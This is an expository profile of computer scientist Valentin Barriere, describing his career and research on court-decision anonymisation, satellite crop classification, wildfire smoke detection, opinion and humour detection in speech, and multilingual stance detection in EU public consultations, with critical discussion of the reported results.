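# Valentin Barriere: from affective computing in Paris to language research in Chile

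## His career and the institutions he has worked for

Valentin Barriere is a French computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the automatic analysis and production of human language. He is an assistant professor in the computer science department of the University of Chile in Santiago. On his homepage, he says he specialises in machine learning for the study of social interactions, using text, sound and video, and lists multilingual debates, social bias, explainable AI and satellite data among his subjects. Much of that range comes from his employers, which have included France's highest civil and criminal court and the European Commission.

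In most of his language work, people label a collection of texts by hand, and a program learns to give the same labels to new texts. Such a program, called a classifier, assigns each input, such as a tweet, to one of a fixed set of labels. Researchers now usually start from a pre-trained language model, which has learned to predict words in large amounts of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning needs far fewer labelled examples than training a classifier from scratch, because the model has already learned general patterns of the language.

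### From aeronautics to affective computing

Barriere trained as an aeronautical engineer. From 2010 to 2015 he studied at the École nationale de l'aviation civile (ENAC), the French state school for civil aviation in Toulouse, where he specialised in aerospace telecommunications and computing. He spent the 2014–15 academic year in Prague studying image processing and machine learning. His research began in 2015 with a six-month internship under Thomas Pellegrini at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. There he trained neural networks on sound for tasks that included estimating the emotion in a piece of music moment by moment.

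In October 2015 he started a doctorate at Télécom ParisTech, a Paris engineering school now called Télécom Paris, with Chloé Clavel and Slim Essid. He studied opinion in spoken interaction, a topic in affective computing, which is research on systems that recognise or express emotions, opinions and attitudes. He completed the doctorate in 2019. From October 2018 to March 2019 he also lectured on data mining and language processing at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (CNAM), a public institution known mainly for adult higher education.

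### Names in court decisions

From March 2019 to January 2020, Barriere worked at the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil and criminal cases. He joined through Entrepreneurs d'intérêt général, a government programme that places digital specialists in public bodies for a limited term. The court's Open Justice project aimed to give every citizen a searchable database of anonymised decisions. *May I Check Again?* (Barriere and Fouret, 2019) reports that French courts issue about 3.8 million decisions a year, too many to anonymise by hand.

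Named entity recognition, the automatic marking of the names of people, places and organisations in a text, replaces the marking a clerk would do by hand. Barriere and his colleague Amaury Fouret adapted it to four categories: private individuals, court members and lawyers, addresses, and dates of birth. A legal expert marked these in 94 real decisions, which contained about 11,200 sentences.

Typing errors were the particular difficulty. If someone leaves out a space and types "MS.LAVERGNE", a model that considers each sentence alone may miss the name. The correct spelling often appears a few sentences away, and the method uses it. Barriere and Fouret first trained an ordinary recognition model. For each sentence, that model marked the names in the surrounding text, and the program collected them into a small dictionary of candidates sorted by category. The program then compared every word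 of the sentence with the candidates, measuring how few letters it had to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn the word into the candidate, and how long a string of letters the two shared. This gave each word four scores, one for each category. The scores went into the last layer of a new model, otherwise a copy of the first, which made the final decision.

With a window of 128 sentences, the F1 score rose from 94.85% to 96.52%. F1 combines precision (how many of the marked items are correct) with recall (how many of the true items the model finds). Recall matters more for anonymisation, since a missed name can end up in a public document. The share of missed items fell from 6.4% to 3.8%. About half a point of the F1 gain did not come from context, since it appeared even when the dictionary held nothing from neighbouring sentences.

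A miss rate of 3.8% still seems too high for publication without human checks, although the figure includes the names of judges and lawyers, which did not need removing. The test was also small, covering 17 decisions with only 18 dates of birth, so the overall score gives almost no indication of how well the model finds birth dates. Barriere and Fouret also relied on one expert's labels, which no second annotator checked.

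### Crop histories as sentences

In April 2020 Barriere joined the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, where he worked in a text mining team until November 2022. Alexandra Balahur and Guillaume Jacquet were his main co-authors there on language research, including the datasets of public debates. He also worked with Martin Claverie, a colleague at the JRC, on using satellite data to identify the crop growing in each field.

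Agencies use such maps to estimate harvests and monitor food security. The usual method is to follow a field's reflected light through one growing season. Barriere, Claverie and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Crop Classification by Hierarchically Fusing Satellite, Rotational, and Contextual Data*, also used the crops farmers had grown on the same field in earlier years and the mix of crops within ten kilometres. The journal *Remote Sensing of Environment* published the work in 2024. The crop labels came from declarations farmers file for European Union subsidies, and the dataset covers about 7.4 million parcels in France and the Netherlands.

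The design draws heavily on his earlier subject. The team treated a field's sequence of crops like the words of a sentence, so predicting this year's crop resembles predicting the next word. The satellite signal corresponded to a speaker's intonation and rhythm, and the local crop mix to the words a speaker generally uses. One network processed the satellite measurements within each season. A second network took that output, together with the crop history, and worked across the years. The team trained the models on seasons up to 2018, tuned them on 2019 and tested them on 2020.

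| Information given to the model | Accuracy, France (151 crop types) | Accuracy, Netherlands (141 crop types) |
|---|---|---|
| Past crops only | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Satellite data from one season only | 64.0% | 89.8% |
| Past crops and satellite data | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Past crops, satellite data and local crop mix | 85.4% | 93.6% |

In France neither source of information did well alone, and together they added about twenty points. Most of that gain came from including past crops in any form, since a simpler earlier design that summed them and ignored their order already reached 82.7% in the same test. The local crop mix raised French accuracy slightly, but the average F1 across all 151 crop types fell from 43.2% to 38.1%. That average gives a rare crop the same weight as wheat, so the model had probably improved on common crops and got worse on rare ones.

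Barriere and colleagues also tested how well the system transfers between countries. A model trained only on French fields identified 47.3% of Dutch fields correctly. Further training on 1,024 Dutch examples from each crop group raised this to 84.9%, compared with 80.8% for a model trained on those Dutch examples alone. Training data from another country therefore helps, but local labels are still needed. The same would presumably hold in Chile, where Barriere has since begun a national crop-monitoring project.

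### Chile and the wildfire cameras

Barriere became a researcher at the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (CENIA), Chile's national AI research centre, in December 2022. In January 2023 he gave a short talk at the Universidad de Chile, a public research university, where he listed his interests as multimodality, the dynamics of interactions, multilinguality and bias detection in sentiment analysis. The university hired him as an assistant professor in December 2023.

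The Universidad de Chile's electoral roll for the 2026 election of a dean still listed him at that rank. His full-time post at CENIA ended when he moved, but he still listed both affiliations on a 2024 paper about wildfires, and CENIA is also among the institutions behind that paper's June 2026 successor.

Both papers come from a collaboration with PyroNear, a French non-governmental organisation that mounts cameras on lookout towers to detect fires while they are still faint plumes of smoke, before flames are visible. *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built a dataset of such fires. A script collected one image a minute from each of about 130 public cameras in the western United States, some 187,000 images a day. An existing smoke detector picked out possible fires, and the team kept the images from the fifteen minutes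 before and after each one. It added footage from PyroNear's own 38 cameras in France and Spain.

Volunteers then marked the smoke in batches of 150 images, spending less than 15 minutes on each batch. Five people labelled each image in the main campaign. The team kept images in which the detector had mistaken clouds, fog or reflected sunlight for smoke, because a usable system has to learn to ignore these. The box around a plume covered only 0.6% of the image on average in the video part of the 2024 dataset, compared with 14% in SmokeFrames, an older collection.

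The current version of PyroNear's dataset has 640 fires and about 50,000 images from France, Spain, Chile and the United States, as Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Real-World Benchmark for Early Wildfire Detection Using Sequential Data*. A small standard detector reaches an F1 of about 70% on it, but that score depends as much on how hard the images are as on how good the detector is. A comparison from the 2024 version is more informative. The team trained the same detector on each of six datasets and tested it on all of them. Training on PyroNear's images gave the best average F1, 63.9%, while training on the other five gave averages from 44.7% to 60.2%.

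The team also developed a model that examines a sequence of images. In the 2024 experiments it raised recall from 52.9% to 57.8%, while precision fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.2%. It is less clear whether the model also raises the alarm sooner. In the main results, the average delay fell from 1 minute 46 seconds with single images to 1 minute 5 seconds with sequences. But for 38 videos listed in the supplement, Lostanlen and colleagues reported a longer average delay with the sequence model (1.18 minutes) than with single images (0.76 minutes). The 2026 article again reports earlier detection with the sequence model. PyroNear already uses the team's models in several countries, on Raspberry Pis, cheap computers about the size of a bank card.

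### Grants, publications and students

In his curriculum vitae of November 2024, Barriere listed five grants he had won as principal investigator, all in Chile. The largest was 700,000 US dollars from Fondef, the state fund for applied research, for a national system to monitor agricultural production using satellite data and crowd-sourced reports. It started in October 2024. Fondef also granted 230,000 dollars for fAIrefighter, a tool to detect wildfires and predict their spread, which started in June 2024. The other three grants were 90,000 dollars for a wildfire detection platform, 13,000 for a project on how groups of people argue, and 8,000 for a study of social bias in language models.

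About 98% of the money went to crops and fires, but his publications show a different balance. The Universidad de Chile's *Publications of Valentín Barriere by year* has thirteen entries for 2023 to 2025. Only two of them, the crop article and a 2025 workshop paper on adapting large satellite-image models, concern satellite data. Most of the rest are about language. The gap probably has more to do with what each kind of work costs, and with what Fondef exists to fund, than with his own priorities. A bias study can use public models and a few thousand sentences, whereas a national monitoring system needs field data and engineers. For 2026, the department's record, *Publications of Valentín Barriere*, has a single entry, the PyroNear article.

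Barriere's applied work has also led to a role outside the university, advising CopernicusLAC in Chile, part of an effort to extend the European Union's Copernicus Earth observation programme to Latin America and the Caribbean. He names Chile's agriculture ministry and its national parks office among his partners.

His co-authors have mostly changed with his employer. He worked with Clavel and Essid in Paris, although a paper with them on material from the doctoral period appeared as late as 2022. João Sedoc and Shabnam Tafreshi, with whom he has organised workshops on sentiment and emotion since 2021, worked with him both before and after his move from the JRC to Chile, as did Claverie. In Santiago his most regular co-author is Cristian Buc, who worked with him on interpretable language models and on the wildfire papers. Sebastián Cifuentes joined him for the two bias papers of 2024.

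Another close colleague is Felipe Bravo-Márquez, an associate professor at the University of Chile who also studies fairness in language processing. He and Barriere wrote a 2025 paper on bias evaluation with Tamara Quiroga. The two have also jointly supervised Benjamín Farías's doctorate since 2025, according to Bravo-Márquez's profile at ANID, Chile's national research agency.

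## Opinion, emotion and humour in speech and conversation

For his doctorate, Barriere studied how a program can work out what people like and dislike from what they say aloud. He lists it in his curriculum vitae as *Hybrid Models for Opinion Analysis in Speech Interactions* (Barriere, 2024). An opinion here is a speaker's positive or negative evaluation of something, such as a film. In *Opinions in Interactions*, Barriere, Essid and Clavel (2022) distinguish opinions, which people construct from what they know or believe about a topic, from emotions, which are physiological. For example, someone can call a phone badly made without being upset about it.

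Barriere also used the word "attitude" in his doctoral work. In *Toward a detection model of affects, appreciations, jugements within human-agent interactions* (2015), which concerns conversations with virtual agents, the term covers feelings, evaluations of things and judgements of behaviour, following the linguists Martin and White. He seems to have used "opinion" and "attitude" almost interchangeably, since he describes his doctoral work as detecting opinions, attitudes, and likes and dislikes.

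### Why speech is harder than written reviews

A program can use punctuation to split a written review into sentences and look for praise or complaint in each. Speech is harder to split because speakers leave sentences unfinished, start again and fill gaps with "uh". Conversation adds another difficulty because the meaning of a turn often depends on the turn before it. Conversation analysts call two successive turns that belong together an adjacency pair. *Sequential annotations for naturally-occurring HRI* (2023) gives the examples of a greeting answered by a greeting and an offer followed by acceptance or rejection.

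In an invented example, a virtual agent asks, "So the hotel was too noisy for you?", and the user answers, "Yeah, uh, I mean, yeah, a bit." The answer is plainly a complaint when read with the question. On its own, it does not mention a hotel and contains no negative word, so a program that counts positive and negative words might well classify it as positive.

Companies had a practical interest in solving this problem. In *Multimodal Analysis of Opinions in Interactions*, Clavel described the MAOI project, which aimed to extract users' preferences from conversation and add them to the profiles kept by companion robots and voice assistants. France's national research agency gave the project 151,740 euros for 36 months, and its website names Barriere as a main contributor. Clavel chose conditional random fields, a family of models, over deep learning because deep networks need a lot of data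 and few recordings existed of people talking face to face with virtual agents.

### How a hidden conditional random field works

Barriere used a variant, the hidden conditional random field, which takes a sequence of any length and returns one label for the whole. For a spoken film review, the program first cuts the transcript into segments wherever the speaker pauses, and describes each segment by a list of numbers. It then assumes that each segment has a hidden state, drawn from a small set of perhaps five. Nobody labels these states, and training settles what they stand for. Finally, the program considers every way of assigning states to the segments, scores how well each assignment fits a "positive" label and a "negative" one, and adds up the results for each label. In symbols:

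P(y|x) = Σ_h exp(θ·Φ(y,h,x)) / Σ_{y′,h} exp(θ·Φ(y′,h,x))

- x is the sequence of segments, and y is the label under consideration, here "positive" or "negative".
- h is one possible sequence of hidden states, with one state for each segment. Σ_h adds over all such sequences.
- Φ(y,h,x) is a list of numbers describing how the label, the states and the segments occur together.
- θ is the list of weights the model learns, one for each number in Φ. The product θ·Φ multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results into a single score.
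- exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive.
- y′ runs over all the labels, so the bottom line is the total for every label together, and the probabilities add up to one.

If the sum on the top line came to 6 for "positive" and 2 for "negative", the review would be positive with a probability of 6/8, or 75%.

The score θ·Φ has three parts. The first measures how well each segment's features match its state, the second how well each state matches the label, and the third how well each step from one state to the next matches the label. Because of the third part, praise followed by complaint can score differently from complaint followed by praise. A review of 39 segments with five possible states has about 10²⁷ state sequences, but a standard algorithm can sum over them without listing them, since each term of the score involves at most two neighbouring states. Training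 adjusts θ to make the correct labels of the training reviews as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

### Film reviews

In *Opinion Dynamics Modeling for Movie Review Transcripts Classification* (2017), Barriere, Clavel and Essid tested the model on ICT-MMMO, a collection of film reviews that amateurs had recorded on video. Annotators had scored each review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The team discarded the neutral reviews, which left 321 videos, 205 positive and 116 negative. These contained 13 hours 12 minutes of sound and about 143,000 words. The team worked from manual transcripts and used the sound only to find pauses.

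The word "hybrid" in the doctorate's title refers to the combination of learned features with features based on linguists' knowledge. The learned features were vectors of 300 numbers, one for each word, which an existing program, word2vec, had computed from the contexts of words in a corpus of 100 billion words. For the linguistic features, sentiment lexicons provided scores for words such as "awesome", and rules adjusted these scores for negation and for intensifiers such as "very". A model could hardly have learned the effect of negation from only 321 reviews. The team also counted hesitations and parts of speech, and used the transcribers' notes on laughter, volume and intonation.

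They compared it with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the whole review and ignores their order, and with a recurrent neural network, which processes the segments in sequence. The main measure was again F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. The overall figure is the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative reviews, weighted by the number of each.

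| Model and features | Shortest pause that splits segments | F1, all reviews | F1, negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" | – | 50% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, word sequences | – | 78% | 69% |
| Logistic regression, hybrid features | – | 79% | 72% |
| Recurrent network, hybrid features | 150 ms | 78% | 68% |
| Hidden conditional random field, word sequences | 150 ms | 78% | 67% |
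| Hidden conditional random field, hybrid features | 150 ms | 80% | 72% |
| Hidden conditional random field, hybrid features | 300 ms | 82% | 75% |
| Hidden conditional random field, hybrid features | 500 ms | 77% | 67% |

The main result was 82%, but the advantage over other methods is fragile. At 150 milliseconds, the only pause length at which the team tested the recurrent network, the lead was two points over that network and one over logistic regression. Changing the pause length alone moved the score by five points. The team also chose the best pause length using the same test results they reported, which tends to inflate the best score. They acknowledged that the improvement on negative reviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.15) and that they needed a larger corpus.

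After training, one of the model's five hidden states was associated with positive reviews and responded to words such as "fantastic", while another was associated with negative reviews and words such as "disappointing" and "failure". The other three were roughly neutral. Direct transitions between the positive and negative states were very improbable, so a review that changed sentiment passed through a neutral state.

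Barriere and colleagues argued that the neutral states also compensated for a mismatch between writing and speech. The word vectors came from written text, where "uhm" may be a deliberate way of sounding negative. In speech it is usually just hesitation. "Thanks" is positive in writing, but speakers in these videos often used it only to thank people for watching. Both words matched the neutral states best, so they had little influence on the final label. This explanation fits the weights the team printed, but they did not test it, for example by removing the neutral states.

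Many of the errors involved reviewers who gave their own opinion only briefly, and some involved reviewers who spent time on other people's opinions or on subjects other than the film. The model did not represent what an opinion was about, so strong words about anything could change the label it predicted.

### Conversations with a virtual agent

Barriere, Clavel and Essid (2018) moved from film reviewers, who talk alone, to dialogue in *Attitude Classification in Adjacency Pairs of a Human-Agent Interaction*. They used SEMAINE, a corpus of conversations between a user and an operator playing a virtual agent. Each sequence was now an adjacency pair (a turn and the reply to it), described word by word, and the task was to classify the user's attitude. They took the label from the single most probable sequence of hidden states and reached an F1 of 0.80. Pairing the turns handles cases like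 the noisy hotel, but an opinion can also depend on something a speaker mentioned several minutes earlier, which a single pair does not contain.

The 2022 work on SEMAINE supplied new labels for these conversations, covering 79 sessions with 5,627 speech turns and 6 hours 20 minutes of talk. Three crowdworkers labelled each session after practising on a short dummy conversation. They listened to every turn with the previous one in view. Beginners often marked a cheerful tone as a positive opinion, or treated the agent's provocative questions as opinions. The MAOI project had planned to mark the holder and target of each opinion as well, but the published labels give only the polarity of the turn.

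The crowdworkers often disagreed. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and reaches 100 when annotators agree completely. Alpha was 57.8 with a separate category for mixed opinions and 66.3 without it, just under the 66.7 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum. The team considered this acceptable for such a subjective task, which seems fair, but some of a classifier's "errors" will then be cases on which people disagree.

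By majority vote, 48% of the turns contained an opinion, and users tended to match the agent's tone. Positive opinions appeared in 42% of users' turns with Poppy, one of the more positive of the four agent characters, and in 20% with the aggressive Spike. Opinion correlated at only 0.29 with how pleasant the speaker's emotion was. This supports the distinction between opinion and emotion but does not prove it, since noisy labels also lower a correlation.

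Barriere and colleagues also trained a classifier on these labels. DialogueRNN, an existing recurrent network for emotion in conversation, reached an F1 of 49.6%. A version with text features from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, reached 72.1%. Some of the gain may have come from the manual transcripts used to compute the new features, but the 22-point gain is far larger than any in the film-review table. These results are not directly comparable with the 80% from 2018, because that experiment classified only the user's attitudes, while the new labels cover both speakers.

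RoBERTa is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word with a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "yeah" can have different vectors after a complaint and after a compliment. Pre-trained transformers have since replaced hidden conditional random fields for tasks like these, and they handle much of what once required hand-built lexicons and negation rules and specially designed neutral states. The 2017 and 2018 models are therefore mostly of historical interest, though five hidden states were easier to inspect than a transformer is.

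### Empathy and emotion as shared tasks

From 2021 to 2024 Barriere helped to organise shared tasks at WASSA, an annual workshop on subjectivity, sentiment and social media. He was the main organiser in 2022 and 2023. In a shared task, organisers release labelled data and a common test, and research teams compete to predict the test labels.

In the 2021 task, teams predicted people's empathy and emotion from their reactions to news stories. The 2022 edition added personality, and in 2023 the organisers extended the task from individual reactions to conversations. Barriere had also worked on conversations in his doctorate, but this time he and his colleagues defined the problem and supplied the test, while other teams built most of the models.

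### Laughter as a label for humour

Barriere writes on his homepage that he is "going back to the modeling of multimodal social interactions", meaning work that combines words with sound and images. The first large result is a dataset of stand-up comedy, described in *StandUp4AI* (Barriere, Gomez and colleagues, 2025). It contains 3,617 YouTube videos, 334 hours in all, in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Hungarian and Czech. French has the most, at 86 hours, while Hungarian and Czech have about 11 each.

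Most earlier research on humour in video used programs to predict whether a passage ended in a punchline. That suits a joke with one laugh at the end, but comedians often get several laughs within a sentence, and add short comments after the punchline, called tags, to keep the laughter going. The team therefore gave every word a yes-or-no label for whether the audience started or continued laughing right after it. A conversational agent trained on these labels could in principle predict when to start laughing and when to stop.

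Labelling almost three million words by hand would have been impractical, so the team used the audience's laughter as labels. An existing detector located laughter in the audio, and two speech recognition programs, Whisper and WhisperX, gave the time of each word. The detector missed many laughs, but the team recovered some by comparing the two programs' timings. When laughter interrupts speech, Whisper tends to add the laugh's duration to the following word, while WhisperX adds it to the preceding one. Where the two stretched words overlap, there is probably a laugh. In 50 videos, this method produced 376 candidates, of which 208 were real laughs that the detector had missed. The team trained a small classifier on the candidates to filter out applause, noise and silence.

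They then marked the laughter by hand in 70 other videos, ten for each language, as a test set. The F1 score for detecting laughter rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Recall was still only 0.49, so the automatic labels miss about half of the laughs, even though a detection needed only a fairly small overlap to count as correct.

For the baseline, the team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, to predict laughter from the words alone. Trained on all seven languages, it had an average F1 of 42.4%, against 39.4% for models trained on one language each. The single-language model did better only in French, and only slightly. Barriere and colleagues take the difference as a sign that diverse data helps, though the multilingual model also had several times more training data. The recovered laughs made almost no difference to the average, which was 42.2% without them.

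A score of 42% is low but well above guessing. The automatic labels mark laughter after about 4.4% of words, so a program that predicted laughter after every word would have an F1 of about 8.5%. Much of what makes an audience laugh is also missing from a transcript. The team released data on comedians' facial movements and poses and on camera changes, but had not yet used it in a model.

Laughter is also an imperfect measure of humour. The labels don't distinguish a chuckle from a roar, because the volume of the recordings varied too much to compare them. A good joke that fails with one audience counts as unfunny, and a laugh at a grimace is assigned to whatever word the comedian had just spoken. Audiences also laugh out of politeness, and they may smile at a line without making a sound. The baseline predicts where these particular audiences laughed audibly, which would be useful for timing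 an agent's responses but much less useful for understanding why something is funny.

### Arguments in groups

The other part of this return is a planned study of how people argue in groups. *Change my view!* (2025) advertises a funded thesis for a student to build models that detect persuasion, empathy and emotion in video, along with models that analyse the text of the arguments. The student would also adapt an annotation scheme for written arguments to video, and help record debates in Chilean Spanish, and if possible in French, on political questions that divide both Chile and France. The Universidad de Chile has also listed the project as an available student topic.

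In April 2024 Barriere applied for a grant from Fondecyt, a Chilean research fund, for a version in which a virtual character with a face and body (an embodied conversational agent) would assist the group. The agent would have to follow several speakers at once and work out whose argument each was answering, which is much harder than interpreting one user's reply to one question.

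## Stance in multilingual public debates

At the Joint Research Centre, Barriere moved from studying opinions in conversation to studying stance, or whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a stated target, such as a proposal. Sentiment, or how positive or negative the tone is, can differ from stance. Suppose someone on a public forum proposes a tax on aviation fuel, and a reader comments, "It's shameful that a flight to Majorca costs less than the train to the airport." The tone is negative, but the comment supports the tax. The same comment would oppose a proposal to subsidise regional airports. A sentiment classifier would give the same answer both times because it takes only the comment as input, whereas a stance classifier also needs the proposal.

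Barriere wanted to apply stance detection to online consultations, where citizens comment on public policy. The European Commission runs a site for feedback on its plans, *Have Your Say*, but according to *Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025), it lacks effective ways to structure and analyse what people write. Most earlier stance datasets were of little help because they covered a few fixed targets, such as Hillary Clinton or abortion, and often only in English. The European Union has 24 official languages, and a large consultation can produce thousands of proposals, most with only a few comments. New proposals also appear while the consultation is running, so a useful model has to handle targets that were not in its training data.

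### Borrowing English data for other languages

Barriere had already worked on the language problem with Alexandra Balahur, for sentiment instead of stance, in *Improving Sentiment Analysis over non-English Tweets using Multilingual Transformers and Automatic Translation* (2020). They had about 62,000 labelled tweets in English but fewer than 10,000 in each of French, German, Spanish and Italian. They used XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), the multilingual transformer that Barriere later used for the stand-up comedy data. A single model handles all the languages, so some of what it learns from English tweets carries over to the others.

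They first trained the model on 47,762 English tweets and then fine-tuned it on tweets in the target language. To get more data, they translated every tweet with the Commission's own software and kept its sentiment label. With each tweet in five languages, the English set grew to 238,810 examples. Some translations were clumsy. In one English tweet, the writer would rather "run into a burning building" than use Excel. The French version says "fall" instead of "run", but it keeps the sentiment, which is what matters for training.

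The scores below are macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Language | Training tweets in that language | No English tweets | English tweets added | English tweets and translations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2,133 | 63.2% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Italian | 6,534 | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| French | 6,489 | 72.4% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| German | 4,925 | 73.9% | 74.8% | 74.7% |

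The average across the four languages rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. Most of this gain came from the English tweets, and translation contributed only 0.9 points. Barriere and Balahur suggested that Spanish gained more than German because it had less training data. Italian doesn't fit this explanation, since it had the largest training set of the four and still gained 5.4 points. The two languages with the lowest starting scores gained the most, though four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

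### Debating Europe

To handle unseen targets, Barriere and his colleagues adopted a technique from X-stance, a dataset of 67,271 comments in German, French and Italian that Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich had collected from the Swiss voting application Smartvote. The model's input is the target, phrased as a question, followed by the comment. A model trained on comments about nuclear power can then make predictions for a question about wind farms, because it encodes some of the meaning of the words in both questions. This works fairly well. On X-stance, XLM-R scored 77.1 on questions included in its training data and 72.2 on new ones.

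X-stance contains separate answers to questions, with no discussion between users. For *Debating Europe*, Barriere, Balahur and Ravenet (2022) therefore collected 125,798 comments from 1,406 debates on the Debating Europe website. An expert labelled the 2,523 comments (given as 2,600 in the abstract) in 18 debates related to the European Green Deal, the EU's programme of climate and environmental policy. The questions included "Should we all eat less meat?" and "Should plastic packaging be banned?" About 40% of the labelled comments answered yes, 19% answered no, 11% were neutral and 29% did not answer the question. The team merged the last two groups.

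With only one annotator, they could not measure agreement. They tested the labels indirectly by training XLM-R on them before training it on X-stance, which raised the X-stance scores by about one point. The labels must therefore contain some useful information, but the gain doesn't measure how often a second annotator would have chosen differently.

The team also gave the model the preceding comment, much as Barriere had paired speech turns in his doctorate. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7%. Adding a second earlier comment did not improve it further.

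### Self-training on unlabelled comments

The expert had labelled only 2% of the comments on the site. To use the rest, the team turned to self-training, in which a model's own predictions become training data:

1. Train the model on the labelled comments.
2. Have it predict a label for every unlabelled comment, with a probability.
3. Keep the comments whose predicted label has a probability above 0.99.
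4. Choose a limited number of these at random, with equal numbers for each label.
5. Add them to the training set as if the predicted labels were correct, train again, and repeat up to five times.

The model can learn from its own mistakes. If it predicts "yes" too often, then without restrictions it adds mostly "yes" examples to its training data, which makes the problem worse. When the team kept every prediction above 0.99, the predicted labels eventually outnumbered the expert's by more than 30 to 1, and accuracy fell for the model that had already trained on X-stance. The limit and the equal numbers in step 4 are meant to prevent this.

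Barriere and colleagues reported an accuracy gain of 3.4 percentage points over a plain XLM-R model, from 70.1% to 73.5%. Training on X-stance first added 2.0 points, and self-training added the other 1.4. The test set had only about 500 comments, so 1.4 points is roughly seven comments, which could easily be chance. Taking the 600 most confident predictions in each round, without balancing the labels, gave 73.3%, almost the same as the balanced method. The balanced method had a clearer advantage when the model had not seen X-stance, with 72.7% against 69.5%.

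Researchers have since tried using language models to write the missing examples. *The Power of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data for Stance Detection* (2024) uses a model to generate English comments on an X-stance question and a translation program to turn them into German training data.

### CoFE and conversations across languages

In 2021, the EU opened an online platform for its consultation, the Conference on the Future of Europe. Anyone could post a proposal, comment on one or reply to a comment, and the platform translated every text automatically. In *CoFE*, Barriere, Jacquet and Hemamou (2022) turned this material into a dataset of about 4,200 proposals and 20,000 comments in 26 languages, including Catalan and Esperanto. English, German and French were the most common.

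They describe the dataset as "intra-multilingual", meaning that a single discussion can contain several languages. For example, a Polish speaker objected in Polish to a Spanish proposal titled "Europa sí, pero no así" ("Europe yes, but not like this"). More than 40% of the proposal-comment pairs involve two languages. X-stance is also multilingual, but each comment is in the same language as its question.

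Users could label their own comments' stance as for or against a proposal, and 6,985 comments had such a label. These labels reflect what the writers meant, but there was no neutral option, and about 78% were in favour. Fifteen annotators also labelled comments in English, French, German, Italian, Greek and Hungarian as for, against or neutral, which gave 1,206 usable labels. The annotators' agreement was somewhat better than it was for spoken opinions in the SEMAINE conversations, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (69 on the scale used for SEMAINE).

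### Combining the datasets

The large datasets had two labels and the small ones three, so Barriere and Balahur (2023), in *Multilingual Multi-Target Stance Recognition in Online Public Consultations*, trained XLM-R in two steps. The first step used the for-or-against labels of X-stance and CoFE's users, and the second used the three-way labels of Debating Europe. Some versions also used 1,414 newly annotated CoFE comments in the second step. The test set was a slightly enlarged version of the original set labelled by annotators, with about 1,230 comments.

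| Training data and method | F1, against | F1, neutral | F1, in favour | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-stance and Debating Europe only | 45.3% | 44.0% | 62.6% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Users' CoFE labels added, except on test proposals | 54.3% | 41.4% | 77.3% | 63.0% | 57.6% |
| All users' CoFE labels added | 52.9% | 45.0% | 76.3% | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| Annotators' CoFE labels also added | 57.3% | 40.2% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
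| Balanced self-training also added | 57.6% | 52.7% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 63.2% |

The two steps were necessary. When the team trained on the users' CoFE labels and the other two datasets together, F1 for neutral comments was 0.6%, so the model almost never used that label.

A model trained without any CoFE data was surprisingly little help on this platform. Its accuracy was 52.7%, while a program that always answers "in favour" would reach 55.2%. The model was still more useful than that program, which never identifies opponents, but it would be a poor basis for counting supporters. Adding comments from the same platform improved results by ten points, even when they concerned other proposals. Whether the model had seen the particular proposals before made almost no difference.

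Self-training again helped mainly with neutral comments. Accuracy rose by only half a point with the best settings and fell with the other four the team tried. They compared these settings on the test set itself, so 63.2% is probably a little too high.

Barriere and Balahur also tested the model without CoFE data on ten English datasets from other sources. On the five with three labels, it labeled almost everything neutral and averaged 19.2%, compared with 35.4% for an earlier model. It scored higher than that model on the five with two labels, 48.9% to 37.8%.

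### The Touché shared task

CoFE became the basis of a 2023 shared task at Touché, a series of competitions on the automatic analysis of arguments. According to the Universidad de Chile's announcement of a talk he gave that April, Barriere was the task's main organiser. Touché's *Intra-Multilingual Multi-Target Stance Classification 2023* (2023) describes two versions of the task, one in which teams could not train on comments from the debates in the test set and one in which they could use all the data.

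Only two teams took part, and neither beat the organisers' baseline, which was Barriere's two-step model without self-training. In their overview of the competition, Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) reported best macro-F1 scores of 41.7% and 35.0% for the teams, compared with 57.7% and 59.3% for the baseline. With so few entrants, the comparison is weak evidence of how good the baseline is.

In *Queen of Swords at Touché 2023*, Schäfer (2023) fine-tuned a multilingual transformer that reached a macro-F1 of 88.6% on comments set aside from the training data, but only 41.7% in the competition. Schäfer thought the score fell probably because the set-aside comments were about the same proposals as the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score was even lower, at 32.4%, in the version of the task that allowed training on the test proposals. The mix of labels may have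 mattered more. Neutral comments made up about 7% of Schäfer's labelled data in the first version, compared with 27% of the competition's test set. Schäfer also used self-training without balancing the labels, and in the second version added 10,726 predicted labels to about 8,400 real ones.

### Could a government use it?

Barriere and Balahur present consultation platforms as a unique opportunity to study public opinion, and hope that analysing them will help reduce language barriers in democratic processes. Bondarenko and colleagues say one aim of the Touché task is to help decision-makers. An accuracy of 67.8% seems good enough to sort comments for a human reader, for instance by collecting likely objections to a proposal, but it is too low for reporting how many people support something.

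Errors on single comments probably don't cancel out in the totals, because the model is much better at recognising support than opposition. For example, if a proposal had 60 supporters and 40 opponents, a classifier that recognised 85% of the supporters and 60% of the opponents, and assigned the rest to the wrong side, would count 67 supporters and 33 opponents. An analyst could correct for this by labelling a sample by hand, but would have to do so for each new platform and ideally for each language.

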